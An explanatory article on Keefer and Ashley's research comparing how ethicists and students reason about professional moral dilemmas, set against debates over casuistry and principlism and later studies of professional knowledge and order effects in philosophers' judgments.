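# Keefer and Ashley's comparison of how ethicists and students reason about moral cases

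## The theory behind the study: reasoning from principles and from cases

In 2001 Matthew Keefer and Kevin D. Ashley published an article in the *Journal of Moral Education* comparing how students and ethicists reason about ethical problems in professional life. Ashley, at the University of Pittsburgh, had studied how lawyers argue from decided cases and had helped build computer programs that compare cases. Keefer's background was in the psychology of moral judgment, and his 1994 doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto examined how people deliberate about moral choices and justify them. They made the comparison partly because of a question about teaching. Courses and textbooks in medical ethics relied on case studies, and engineering ethics courses had begun to teach comparison between cases, but it was unclear what students learned from them because experts disagreed about what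 good ethical reasoning is. In *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, a report on a preliminary experiment, Ashley and Keefer (1996) listed some possibilities. Cases might give students examples to remember and compare with new problems, they might give practice in applying general principles, or principles and cases might depend on each other in some more complicated way.

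### Principles as the mark of maturity

The psychologists Jean Piaget, writing in 1932, and Lawrence Kohlberg described moral judgment as developing through stages that end with a person settling practical questions by applying very general principles. Kohlberg gave people dilemmas, the best known being whether a man may steal a drug that his dying wife needs, and scored their reasons rather than their verdicts. On this view, becoming good at ethics largely means learning the right principles and seeing which one applies.

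In *Principles and Particularity* (1994), the bioethicist John Arras described a "deductivist" style of applied ethics, in which the philosopher starts from a theory such as utilitarianism, derives principles about truth-telling or confidentiality from it, and then applies them to the facts to get an answer. Few people adopted this style, and far more in medical ethics took up the looser approach of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which does without an ultimate theory. Beauchamp groups its principles under four headings: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs, and justice in distributing them. He intends the principles to be stronger than rules of thumb but weaker than absolute commands.

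Applying a principle to a simple case can look like logic: lying to patients is wrong, Dr. Jones lied to a patient, so Dr. Jones did wrong. But Dr. Jones may have lied to raise the patient's spirits and help him recover, which the principle of benefiting patients seems to recommend. Arras observes that the syllogism works only because medical ethics has already decided, after a long dispute, that autonomy takes priority in cases of this type. Without such a decision, the reasoner has two conflicting principles and no established ranking between them.

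In 1982 Carol Gilligan criticized the psychological side of this view. She argued that many people facing a moral decision look for a practical solution instead of a principle to base the decision on, and that a theory that treats reasoning from abstract principles as the highest stage of moral development misdescribes them. She linked the difference to gender, but in 1995 Keefer and a colleague published an alternative explanation. Researchers in Kohlberg's tradition later turned to somewhat more specific concepts. In their work on adolescent moral thinking, Thoma, Derryberry and Crowson describe "intermediate concepts" such as informed consent and privacy, which lie between Kohlberg's general stages and the detailed rules of a professional code. Professional ethics courses typically teach these concepts.

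### Casuistry and its vocabulary

The best-known challenge among philosophers came from Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they set out to rehabilitate casuistry, a method of moral reasoning with a long religious history and a bad reputation. Casuistry settles a new case by comparing it with cases whose answer is already clear. Jonsen and Toulmin likened it to the common law, in which judges develop principles by deciding particular disputes.

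Casuists judge a case by comparing it with a paradigm case, a real or invented case in which the right answer is clear. For example, the experiments in which Nazi doctors exposed prisoners to lethal cold are a paradigm of wrongful research. Casuists argue that moral certainty lies in such cases because people are surer that those experiments were wrong than they are of any theory about why.

Casuists also use middle-level principles, which are more specific than a general moral theory and more general than a verdict on one case. For example, a duty to keep a patient's confidence holds unless there is a good reason to break it, and learning what counts as a good reason takes experience with cases. Role-specific obligations, such as a physician's duty to give patients adequate care, are narrower in a different way, because people have them only through their professional role.

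Arras uses an example from research ethics to show how a paradigm bears on a less clear case. The medical director of a nursing home wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat, but the patients cannot give informed consent. Taken alone, the paradigm of the Nazi experiments would rule out research without consent. The casuist also considers the details of the study. Its subjects are patients, whereas the Nazis used enslaved prisoners. The researchers will film meals in a regulated home, with the families' consent and oversight by an ethics committee. These differences may put the study far enough from the paradigm to make it permissible. The casuist therefore learns from the case how much weight to give the principle of consent. Jonsen's *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (1991) adds that unprecedented circumstances sometimes turn a marginal case into a new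 paradigm.

Jonsen and Toulmin had some evidence that people can work like this. Both served on a US national commission on research with human subjects, Jonsen as a commissioner and Toulmin as a consultant. According to their testimony, which Arras recounts in *Methods in Bioethics* (2017), the commissioners disagreed about principles but reached consensus by starting from clear cases and working outwards to difficult ones. They wrote down their principles only at the end, in the Belmont Report. This account is suggestive, but it comes from two participants with a theory to defend. The commissioners may also have agreed on verdicts because they relied on shared principles that nobody had yet put into words.

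### Strong's procedure, worked on a case

The medical ethicist Carson Strong broke the method into steps in 1988. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, a paper on a program that compares pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth, give them in this order:

1. Find the middle-level principles and role-specific duties that bear on the situation.
2. List the courses of action open to the person who must decide.
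3. List the morally relevant factors, meaning the respects in which cases of this type can differ and which matter morally. Looking at other cases of the type helps to find them.
4. For each option, find a paradigm case, actual or hypothetical, in which that option would be justifiable, and name the middle-level principle that would justify it there.
5. Compare the present case with the paradigms, factor by factor, and judge which it is closest to.

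A case in *Methods in Bioethics* supplies material for all five. Robert Johnson, born at 28 weeks to a drug-addicted mother, has spent ten months in intensive care. He has needed a ventilator, has had strokes and a brain bleed, cannot absorb food, and weighs 6.6 pounds. The staff see no hope and feel they are torturing him, but his parents want everything done.

Two principles conflict at the first step. Parents should normally make medical decisions for their children, but doctors need not offer futile treatment. As Robert's doctors and nurses, the staff also have a duty not to hurt him for no benefit. They can continue full treatment or limit it against his parents' wishes. The relevant factors include Robert's chance of benefit, the pain that treatment causes him, and how well his parents understand the outlook (his father asks whether Robert will play football).

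The paradigm for continuing treatment is the ordinary case of informed, well-meaning parents, whose right to decide hardly anyone disputes. The unit's own paradigm for limiting treatment was a case from several years before, in which a child with trisomy 18, a fatal chromosomal disorder, also had its gut outside its body. Surgery would have meant long suffering for a child who was going to die anyway. The parents insisted on surgery as God's will, but the whole team agreed to refuse. At the last step, Robert's team judged his case closer to the trisomy 18 case than to the ordinary one, because in both the treatment was futile and a heavy burden on the child.

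The two cases also differ. The earlier team declined to begin an operation, while Robert's team would be cutting back care that had gone on for ten months. Robert also has several ailments, where the other child had a single fatal diagnosis. Strong's procedure has no rule for how much such differences count, but it does offer a safeguard by requiring a paradigm for every option. A reasoner therefore cannot present only the comparison that favours the answer he already wanted, although he can still choose a weak paradigm for the option he dislikes.

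### Cases do not interpret themselves

The main objection to casuistry is that somebody has to decide what a case is a case of before comparing it with others. Once the staff file Robert's case under "termination of treatment", the cases to compare it with are obvious. They would be quite different if the staff filed it under "how hospitals treat poor families". Arras argues that to place a case in one line of precedents and not another, the casuist needs norms about which features matter, whether or not he states them. He mocks the idea of classifying cases without such norms as "immaculate perception".

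Even a single act can be hard to describe. Stopping a patient's tube feeding might be a killing or a merciful end to useless treatment, and the moral judgment depends largely on which description is chosen. Arras also recalls Robert Burt's reading of a burn patient who refused treatment and asked to die. Burt suggested that the patient was really asking whether the people around him still cared. If Burt was right, applying the principle of autonomy mechanically could end in tragedy because it would misread the request, and comparing the case with other refusals of treatment would go wrong for the same reason.

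This objection affects some casuists more than others. *Methods in Bioethics* distinguishes "hard-core" casuists, who think principles merely summarise verdicts already reached, from moderates, who think principles can be used to guide and criticise those verdicts. The objection damages the hard-core view, which has officially given up the only means of explaining why two cases are alike. Strong's procedure is less vulnerable because it uses principles in its first and fourth steps.

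Arras himself thinks that principles and cases correct each other, a process he calls "reflective equilibrium", John Rawls's term. Considered judgments about clear cases, such as the judgment that slavery is wrong, give a principle its content. People then use the principle to think through less clear cases and refine it in light of their responses. They would have to reject a theory that approved of the Nazi experiments. Principles developed in this way express what people have come to value, not only what they decided in the past, so they give reasons for acting in the next case.

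That seems a sufficient reply to the charge that casuistry is incoherent, but it makes justification depend on how well a decision fits with the rest of a community's judgments, principles and commitments. Arras concedes that the search for fit usually produces controversy instead of a clear answer. Defenders of principles have the same problem, because they have to weigh principles that conflict. Writing exceptions into a principle until it fits the case requires the same judgments about what matters more. By 1994 Beauchamp and Childress had themselves adopted reflective equilibrium and rejected deductivism. The remaining dispute between reformed principlists and moderate casuists was mostly about emphasis.

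### Where the method stands now

Grand theory has not returned to favour since 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, most philosophically inclined writers in the field work somewhere between casuistry or narrative at one end and middle-level norms at the other. But casuistry now has more alternatives than it had in 1988. Saso-Baudaux, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What Clinical Ethical Cases Are*, sort the methods for analysing clinical cases into nine families, including casuistry, pragmatist methods, which treat a case as a situation where doubt has arisen about what to do, and feminist methods, which attend to relationships and to who gets heard.

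The review's authors, most of them practising clinical ethicists in Canada, criticise both casuistry and principlism for offering little detail on how a consultant should build up an understanding of a case, and for glossing over power. A staff member who asks for help with a "difficult patient" may be describing someone whom other staff have treated with racist contempt, and a method that starts from the finished description will miss this. This is the old objection about interpretation, applied to power. They also see a wide gap between published methods, casuistry included, and ethicists' daily work, which includes deciding whether a request raises an ethical problem at all.

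These criticisms deserve somewhat less weight because Saso-Baudaux and colleagues did not attempt an exhaustive review, and for casuistry they rely on two short papers by Jonsen from 1990 and 1991. Their summary of the method covers circumstances, maxims (Jonsen's word for rule-like sayings that express what is at issue) and headings such as the patient's preferences and quality of life. It omits comparison with paradigm cases, which is central to Strong's procedure.

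### A prediction about experienced reasoners

Much of this argument concerns how people ought to reason, but Arras reports that many people in the field believe casuistry also describes how ethicists actually think. Faced with a new patient, ethicists will call this "a Cruzan-type case", after the American litigation over Nancy Cruzan's feeding tube, except that the question is now about antibiotics. They then ask whether the difference matters. If skilled people do think this way, it should show in what they say and write.

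Ashley and Keefer expected that, if casuistry describes skilled moral reasoning, experienced reasoners would compare cases explicitly, and would do so more than beginners. They chose dilemmas that shared principles, duties or conflicts, so that participants could argue from one case to another. The test is demanding because people can match a problem to a remembered case without mentioning it, so silence would not prove that they made no comparison. The prediction is still specific enough to test, and in the 1996 experiment even the experienced group seldom compared cases explicitly.

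## The comparisons of students with experienced reasoners and ethicists

### The 1996 experiment

Ashley and Keefer recruited fourteen novices from one of the best public high schools in the Pittsburgh suburbs. They counted six graduate students in medical ethics at the University of Pittsburgh as experienced reasoners. Over three days, both groups worked through the same twelve dilemmas about whether to disclose information. Nine involved health care workers and their clients, and three involved young adults at work. Ashley and Keefer wanted problems that would interest teenagers and still fall within the graduate students' expertise.

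At each session the participants read between three and six cases and then filled in a questionnaire. Jenny, a patient, planned to leave the hospital, and one question asked whether the resident (a doctor in training) should tell her parents, and why. Another asked whether a woman named Jessica should tell an insurance agent that her patient was on drugs. The published sample questions all ask what somebody should do, and most also ask why. None asks for a comparison with another case, so a participant who made one would have done so unprompted.

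Ashley and Keefer transcribed the answers, divided each protocol, or recorded answer, into parts, and looked at how the writer justified the recommendation. A first reading suggested two main strategies. Writers using the PRINC strategy settled the question with a general principle or norm, while those using the RSO strategy justified their recommendation with a role-specific obligation. During the analysis, Ashley and Keefer added a third, the CONSEQ strategy, because many high school students argued from consequences. One participant wrote that the resident should tell Jenny's parents because she could starve herself to death at a friend's house and the parents might sue the hospital, which could then reprimand the resident.

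### Two answers about Dr. Lewis

Two graduate students' answers to the same question most clearly illustrate the difference between the PRINC and RSO strategies. Dr. Lewis thinks his elderly patient with hypertension needs more than three days in hospital to rest from her demanding family, but Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, will pay for three days at most. The students were asked whether he should report that her condition is more serious than it is.

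One graduate refused outright because a false report would cheat everyone who pays for the system, and considered the patient's trouble with her family at worst a matter for social services. Ashley and Keefer classed this as a PRINC answer and explained its brevity with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that some reasons are "exclusionary", meaning they entitle a person to disregard competing reasons instead of weighing them. Once the graduate had decided that cheating was the issue, the patient's stress no longer counted as a medical concern.

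The other graduate began from the physician's duty to provide adequate care and argued that Dr. Lewis should not give a false diagnosis unless he has no other way to provide that care. He should first try the hospital's fund for free care, a nursing home away from the family, or a different but correct diagnosis that carries longer coverage. If these fail and he believes a longer stay is in the patient's medical interest, he should report the more serious condition and then explain to her what he is doing, so that she is not confused later about her health.

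In this RSO answer, the duty gives Dr. Lewis a goal, and most of the reasoning is about how to reach it without lying. Ashley and Keefer hold that a reasoner can recognize such a duty only by knowing the typical situations in which it applies. They call these situations paradigms. A paradigm in their sense is a type of situation, such as "a doctor with a patient who needs care", so it is considerably more general than a paradigm case in casuistry such as the Nazi cold experiments, which are a particular event.

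### Scoring the answers

All three strategies have the same list of possible parts, and an answer's level depends on which parts it contains. Ashley and Keefer did not assume that people go through the parts in a fixed order, or that anyone would use them all.

- Level A requires a recommended action and a justification for it. The action can be one that the dilemma already offers or a new plan.
- Level B adds hypothetical conditions on which the recommendation depends, or the consequences of following it, or both.
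- Level C requires a further argument. The writer either describes circumstances that would have called for a different action and shows that they do not hold here, or rejects an action as inconsistent with the duty or principle and offers an alternative.

Suppose someone wrote that Dr. Lewis should keep his patient in hospital because a physician must provide adequate care. That would be a level A answer in the RSO strategy. It would rise to level B if the writer added "provided that going home would really endanger her". To reach level C, the writer might add that Dr. Lewis ought to send her to a nursing home if one had a free bed, but that none has.

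### What the two groups did

The graduates used the RSO strategy in 68% of their 63 responses. The high school students' 149 responses were spread far more evenly, with 30% using PRINC, 28% RSO and 24% CONSEQ. The remaining 18% or so had no moral content, were too brief to code, or were mixtures.

The gap in complexity was wider. Nearly 40% of all graduate responses reached level C of the RSO strategy, against about 3% of high school responses. Part of this gap arises because the graduates used the strategy more often. But among RSO answers alone, more than half of the graduates' reached level C, compared with roughly one in nine of the high school students'. Each group wrote a little over forty RSO answers. The high school students could evidently see that a doctor or an employee has special duties, but they seldom asked under what conditions the duty would require something else. They also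 tended not to reach the higher levels when they argued from principles or consequences.

### Why so few comparisons between cases

Even the graduates made few of the explicit comparisons that Ashley and Keefer had expected, so the researchers looked for what the RSO strategy had in common with Strong's procedure. Both spell out the duties of a role, match the dilemma to a paradigm, and describe the problem by the factors or conditions that would change the answer. The graduates were also more likely than the high school students to justify a solution by contrasting it with an imagined variation of the problem. For these reasons, Ashley and Keefer judged the RSO strategy "more 'case-based'" than the other two strategies, though they conceded that it is not strictly case-based.

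If a paradigm can be as general as "a doctor with a patient who needs care", matching a dilemma to it looks much like applying a middle-level principle. The written definition of the RSO strategy even requires justification by "middle-level or higher principles". A follower of Beauchamp and Childress could read the same answers as applying principles made specific enough to fit a profession. The imagined variations are better evidence for casuistry, because each is an invented case that the writer uses to find out where a duty stops. But a defender of principles also needs to know where a principle stops, and could use variations to find out.

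The questionnaire may also have discouraged comparison. Someone asked to write what Victor should do in Case A will probably write about Victor, even if another case suggested the answer. The result therefore counts against the prediction that experienced people openly compare cases without being asked, but it leaves open whether they would do so in a committee that had to justify a decision in light of an earlier one.

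### The proposed role of teaching with cases

Ashley and Keefer explained the difference between the groups by what each strategy requires a person to know. A PRINC answer requires knowing only which principle is decisive and which actions fit it, while an RSO answer requires more knowledge. For example, the graduate who looked for alternatives to a false diagnosis had to know that hospitals may have funds for free care and that a different diagnosis can lead to longer coverage. High school students generally lack such knowledge.

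However, Ashley and Keefer doubted that medical knowledge would be sufficient. Medical schools see a need to teach their students ethics, and they took this as a sign that people with technical expertise may still have to learn how to pose useful hypothetical conditions. This is weak evidence, since a school might teach ethics for many other reasons, such as to change how its students behave.

From this, Keefer and Ashley proposed using cases to teach ethics students a way of reasoning, not just as examples to remember, much as Ashley had earlier used them to teach law students to argue. Comparing cases chosen by a teacher should draw students' attention to role-specific obligations, how these relate to general norms, which facts strengthen or weaken an obligation, and what other actions are possible. If so, case teaching could be useful even though skilled reasoners rarely mention cases,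 because students would be practicing a strategy that they could later use without making such comparisons. The experiment did not test this, because it included no teaching.

### What else could explain the difference

A graduate student in medical ethics differs from a high school student in age, schooling and knowledge of hospitals as well as in ethics training. Graduate students also chose the subject, and may have reasoned differently before they enrolled. Schooling is a particular problem because an answer is scored at a higher level as the writer adds parts to it. A practised writer who says more will therefore tend to score higher, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

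The three workplace dilemmas could have provided a partial check, because medical knowledge helps little with them. A large gap between the groups on those three would have suggested a more general cause, such as ethics training or schooling, but Ashley and Keefer reported only the totals for all twelve dilemmas.

The number of responses also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The six graduates gave 63 responses, an average of between ten and eleven each, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If four graduates always used the RSO strategy and two never did, the result would be almost exactly the reported 68%. That figure would reflect the habits of four people, and a different six might have produced a very different one. The published results are percentages of responses, without a breakdown by person or a statistical test. A gap as large as 40% against 3% is unlikely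 to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

Ashley and Keefer called the results preliminary and said they had not yet checked whether different coders would agree on an answer's strategy or its parts. Coders could easily disagree about the participant who feared that Jenny would starve. The answer appealed to a consequence, but protecting a patient from starvation is also a large part of a resident's job. A coder who knew that an answer came from a graduate student might be more likely to see a professional duty in it. Ashley and Keefer do not mention whether the coders knew who had written each answer.

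### More complex, or better?

The levels were meant to measure competence and sophistication in using a strategy, but they are based on whether an answer contains certain parts, regardless of whether its conclusion is right. This leaves out an important difference between the Dr. Lewis answers. The graduate who gave the more elaborate answer was prepared to deceive Medicare as a last resort, while the one who gave the short answer was not. Many people would think that the short answer gets the main point right, and that a duty to one patient does not justify a false claim on public money, though others would side with the patient.

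Whoever wrote the shorter answer may have considered the alternatives and seen no need to list them, so it would also be unfair to call it thoughtless. Someone in Kohlberg's tradition, which favors general principles, might even rank the shorter answer higher.

Ashley and Keefer also suggested that the RSO strategy is more complex than the others, citing the higher level of the graduates' RSO answers compared with the high school students'. That comparison shows that the graduates used the strategy more fully. Showing that the strategy is more complex would require comparing the same people's RSO and PRINC answers. Ashley and Keefer observe that the great majority of PRINC answers were simple, which is some support, although high school students wrote many of those answers.

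A fairer description of the 1996 result is that people with training in medical ethics wrote answers that were more conditional and more closely tied to professional duties. There are good reasons to want this from a professional, since looking for a third option sometimes uncovers one and stating the conditions of a judgment makes it easier to correct. But to show that the judgments were better, the experiment would have needed a separate standard, such as ratings by ethicists who did not know which group had written each answer.

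### The 2001 comparison

A National Science Foundation award abstract describes a more ambitious next project, which would move from medicine to engineering and build a collection of cases and analyses from textbooks, engineering ethicists and professional engineers. One group of novices would compare parts of the experts' analyses with their own reasoning, while a control group would work on the same problems without the analyses. This design would have tested the teaching proposal directly. However, the abstract describes only what was planned and does not link it to any publication. The plan also involved tutoring by hand, whereas the study that Keefer and Ashley published in 2001 was web-based, so the abstract cannot be used to describe that study.

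In the 2001 article, Keefer and Ashley compared students with ethicists and again found marked differences in knowledge and reasoning. When the ethicists applied principles, they drew on professional knowledge and the obligations of particular roles. The students relied significantly more on common knowledge and justified their answers by more general principles or by consequences. The ethicists were also better at three tasks the study set explicitly: finding further moral issues in a case, assessing the moral implications of actions, and proposing practical alternatives when obligations conflicted. Published summaries of the article omit the number of participants, the text of the cases, the agreement between coders, and the statistical results, so the size of these differences cannot be compared with the 1996 figures.

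Venglar and Theall (2007), in *Case-Based Ethics Education in Physical Therapy*, say more simply that the students answered from common morality and the ethicists from professional morality. They add that the students' ignorance of professional issues limited how much of the threat they could see and how many solutions they could think of. The contrast between the two moralities is a little too sharp, because a physician's duty to provide adequate care is a specific form of the ordinary duty to help people who depend on you, and the Dr. Lewis answer that relied on it also treated lying as something to avoid. Professional morality in this sense includes much of common morality, along with knowledge of where it applies.

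In *Making good use of online case study materials* (2005), Keefer reviewed research on how novices and more experienced people respond to online cases, codes of ethics and commentaries. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, experienced thinkers are more likely to appeal to middle-level principles that identify role-specific obligations, and they make greater use of professional knowledge to recognize moral issues. Their principles are specific enough to include information about a profession, so principles and role obligations are not rivals here, although the names of the 1996 categories might suggest that they are. Moderate casuists and reformed principlists would both expect this, so it does little to decide between them. The review is also not independent confirmation, because Keefer was one of the original investigators.

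The 2001 study improved on the 1996 one in two ways. It compared students with ethicists, who are a better standard of expertise than graduate students. It also asked directly for further issues and alternatives, so students were less likely to score badly merely for not volunteering them. This weakens the suspicion that the 1996 gap came from how much people chose to write.

The teaching proposal still lacked a real test. Venglar and Theall compared ten physical therapy students who had ethics lectures with nine who discussed cases the following year. In focus groups after their clinical placements, the case-based class reported a broader view of the people affected by a decision, while the lecture class thought the course took longer than it needed to. The focus groups collected opinions about the course, but evidence for Ashley and Keefer's proposal would have to show that students who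 had discussed cases paid more attention to duties and the conditions on them when writing answers to new dilemmas.

Ethical skill also remained difficult to separate from professional knowledge. Ethicists who work on professional problems usually know more about the profession than students do, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether a student who learned the facts of medical or engineering practice would still reason like a novice. Testing this would require people who know a profession well but have little training in ethics, or students with equal ethics training who differ in how well they know the subject of the case.

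## Later studies of professional knowledge and ethical expertise

Pinkus, Gloeckner and Fortunato (2015), in *The Role of Professional Knowledge in Case-Based Reasoning in Practical Ethics*, compared students who took the same ethics course but differed in how well they knew the subject of their case. Rosa Lynn Pinkus taught the 14-week course, which was required for graduate students in bioengineering at the University of Pittsburgh. For the final assignment, students wrote and analyzed a case study.

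### Students who know the subject of their case

Pinkus had already seen a contrast between two students in interviews about a case involving an artificial hip. A manager wants to switch to a cheaper material without telling the customer, although nobody has tested its long-term wear. The engineer wants to test it first. Both students saw the problem, and neither would sign the document vouching for the material. One knew that even good implants fail and that engineers can test an alloy for long-term reliability. She would refuse to use the material, start the tests, and accept being fired. The other felt uncomfortable but thought the decision belonged to management.

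When the interviewer asked for similar cases, the first student recalled implants that had reached patients without proper testing, including a Teflon implant that shed toxic particles. The second recalled the dispute between engineers and managers before the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, apparently without noticing that the explosion is a reason not to defer to managers. Pinkus chose this pair for the contrast, so it is only an illustration. But both students could name a comparison when asked. This fits the suspicion that the 1996 questionnaire produced few comparisons partly because respondents were never asked for any.

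The main study covered 61 students over four and a half years. The 13 "experts" were master's and doctoral students, one term away from defending a thesis, who wrote about their own research. The 36 "novices" had not yet committed to a thesis topic and wrote about their laboratory's research area, 12 by choice and 24 because the course by then required it. The other 12 students wrote about a bioengineering topic outside their research.

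Two coders independently checked each paper against a grid of about forty concepts, such as informed consent, conflict of interest and whistle-blowing. The score is the proportion c/(a + b + c), where *a* is the number of concepts the student only named, *b* is the number the student defined without naming, and *c* is the number the student named, defined and applied correctly to the facts of the case. A student who used four concepts, and named, defined and correctly applied three of them, would score 0.75.

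| Group | Students | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, own thesis research | 13 | 0.757 |
| Novices, research area by choice | 12 | 0.507 |
| Novices, research area required | 24 | 0.493 |
| Topic outside own research | 12 | 0.354 |

The 49 students who used their research area did significantly better than the 12 who did not (p = .03), as did the experts alone (p = .01). Pinkus and colleagues also say the experts did significantly better than the novices, but report no separate test of that difference. The two novice groups scored almost the same, so a student's willingness to write about the research area probably mattered little.

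These results support Keefer and Ashley's claim that professional knowledge contributes to ethical analysis, but they do not show that such knowledge is enough, because every student had also taken the ethics course. The experts were also the most advanced students, and all took the course in the last of the five semesters studied, after Pinkus had years to improve it. She and her colleagues acknowledge that they had no formal protocol and that many variables could explain the correlation. Since students wrote their own cases, the experts may have chosen dilemmas that suited the concepts they had learned.

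Pinkus and colleagues explain the result using the work of the cognitive psychologist Micki Chi, who found that children recall as many items as adults when they know the subject well, as some do with dinosaurs or chess. Chi concluded that experts succeed mainly because they represent a problem correctly, which makes the solution apparent, and less because they have better general strategies. If ethics works the same way, teaching students to look for alternatives and state conditions will help only a little until they know enough about the profession to identify them. Keefer and Ashley's proposal for teaching with cases would then work best with cases close to the students' own work.

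### What the scoring grid counts as good analysis

In a 2015 companion paper, Ilya Goldin, Pinkus and Ashley examined the grid and found that independent coders agree on how to apply it and that it detects gains in knowledge. This improves on the 1996 experiment, for which Ashley and Keefer had not yet checked whether coders agreed. Still, two coders can agree that a student defined informed consent correctly without thinking that the student's conclusion was right.

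The score is also a proportion, so a paper that fully applied a single concept would get 1, while one that fully applied eight of ten would get 0.8. A writer who handled a patient's consent sensibly but never used or defined the term would get no credit for it in the numerator. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of whether students had mastered what the course taught, but a poorer measure of skill in people who never took the course or no longer need to spell out its vocabulary.

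Besides the concepts, the coders looked for five broader skills: framing the issue with professional knowledge, seeing it from several perspectives, moving flexibly among those perspectives, using analogous cases, and using a method of moral reasoning. Pinkus and colleagues reported only on professional knowledge and the method of moral reasoning. They therefore did not publish their evidence on whether experts compare cases more than novices do, a pattern close to what casuistry predicts.

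The coding instructions define an analogous case broadly enough to include a change to the facts, such as a student asking "What if the subject was your mother?" The graduate students in the 1996 study tended to contrast a solution with an imagined variation of the problem, so by this definition they compared cases more often than Ashley and Keefer found by looking for explicit comparisons.

### Engineering professors

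Many engineering professors know their profession well but have had little training in ethics. In *Performance of Engineering Faculty on the Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)*, Freeborn, Sweeney and Major (2026) invited 154 engineering professors at the University of Alabama to take a test of moral judgment and analyzed 38 usable responses. Only 15 of the 38 reported that their engineering education had included ethics.

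The test presents six dilemmas, each followed by 12 questions that might matter to the decision. Some questions concern self-interest, others laws and social conventions, and others universal principles of justice (called "post-conventional" questions). A few are nonsense, to catch careless respondents. Respondents rank the four questions they consider most important. A post-conventional question earns four points in first place, three in second, two in third and one in fourth, and the P-score is the share of the 60 available points that a respondent earns. A second score, N2, adds a bonus for rating post-conventional questions above self-interested ones.

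The 20 professors who taught some ethics had a mean P-score of 0.422, and the other 18 had 0.398. The difference was not significant on either score, but the sample was probably too small to detect even a moderate difference. In the published student studies that Freeborn and colleagues list, mean P-scores range from 0.460 to 0.566, so both faculty groups scored below every student group.

Freeborn and colleagues did not test the gap between faculty and students for statistical significance, and their student data came from other studies, several of which examined ethics courses. The N2 comparison is less reliable. They describe the professors who taught no ethics as having the lowest N2 average of any group, 1.576, but they also list two student groups with averages below 0.6. The researchers who studied those students probably used a different scale.

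A more basic difficulty in using the survey to judge Keefer and Ashley's work is that its test follows Kohlberg in ranking universal principles highest, while Keefer and Ashley found that ethicists differed from students in drawing on the obligations of particular roles. In a dilemma about industrial lubricant leaking into groundwater, 24 of the 38 professors put a conventional question first. Someone who reasons from an engineer's contracts, safety standards and duties to a client could score low on the test and still have given a detailed role-specific answer in 1996. The professors who taught ethics presented it mostly through contracts, laws, standards and professional integrity.

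If one accepts the test's ranking, the survey supports Ashley and Keefer's doubt that technical expertise is sufficient. It does not test their comparison with ethicists, because no ethicists took part and no participant had to find a missing issue or propose an alternative.

### The order of the cases

Even a thorough analysis is less trustworthy if its author would have reached a different verdict after reading the same cases in another order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether order affected the verdicts of professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside universities. One pair of scenarios came from the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead of five. In Push, the bystander saves the five by shoving someone into the boxcar's path.

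Among the philosophers, 54% rated the two acts as morally equal when they read Switch first, and 73% did when they read Push first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, 53% and 68% for non-academics, and 50% and 75% for the 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics. The order mostly affected judgments of Switch. People tend to condemn Push in either order, and if they have just done so, they often judge Switch more harshly to match.

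Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect, the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. Many philosophers use it to explain why Push is worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, but only 46% after reading Push first. When the order of two pairs of scenarios influenced answers in the same direction, endorsement ranged from 70% to 28%, and among ethics specialists from 62% to 29%. Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine did not vary with the order of the trolley scenarios. Schwitzgebel interprets this to mean that some philosophers reached a verdict for reasons they were unaware of and then chose a principle to justify it.

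If that is right, Keefer and Ashley could not tell from a protocol whether an ethicist had based the judgment on the obligation cited or had found the obligation afterwards.

The result is a particular difficulty for casuistry, which works by letting one case influence the judgment of another. A casuist could reply that people are surer about Push than about Switch, so it makes sense to judge the less clear case by the clearer one. But then readers who began with Switch should have revised their view of it after reading Push, or at least rated the two cases as the other readers did. Strong's requirement of a paradigm for every option might reduce the problem, but the order experiments did not test it.

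### Familiar cases and settled views

The philosopher Regina Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds the 2012 result puzzling. Philosophers have taught and written about trolley cases for decades, so they should have reported the views they already held, regardless of the order of the questions. She suspects that those whose answers shifted had no settled view. If so, the experiment recorded fleeting reactions rather than the considered judgments on which philosophers try to build theories. Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from using them better, for instance by recognizing and discarding unreliable ones.

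She adds that the order of the scenarios altered only a minority of answers about the doctrine, 42% among philosophers and 34% among ethics specialists. These figures are minimums because they are differences between groups that read the scenarios in different orders, and any philosophers who moved the opposite way would cancel out others who moved in the expected direction.

Three years after the first study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested several of these possibilities in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 philosophers and 921 other people with graduate degrees. Across all participants, the mean rating of Switch on a seven-point scale of badness was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. The rating of Push changed much less (0.18 standard deviations). The philosophers'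 order effects were not detectably smaller than those of the other participants.

Half the participants were told to reflect, including on different versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effect did not shrink. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they knew the cases, had expertise on them or had held a stable opinion beforehand. Depending on the order, 26% or 56% of professors specializing in ethics rated the paired cases as equal, compared with 42% or 52% of the remaining philosophers. The difference in the size of the effect between the two groups could be due to chance.

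This answers much of Rini's objection, although people may be poor judges of whether their own opinions are stable. However, the effect on principles did not replicate. Among philosophers, 59% endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect when Switch came first, and 62% did when Push or a similar case using a trapdoor came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that such effects depend heavily on context. The evidence that order influences verdicts is therefore much better than the evidence that it influences the principles experts cite, though an effect on principles would do more to undermine Keefer and Ashley's reading of their protocols.

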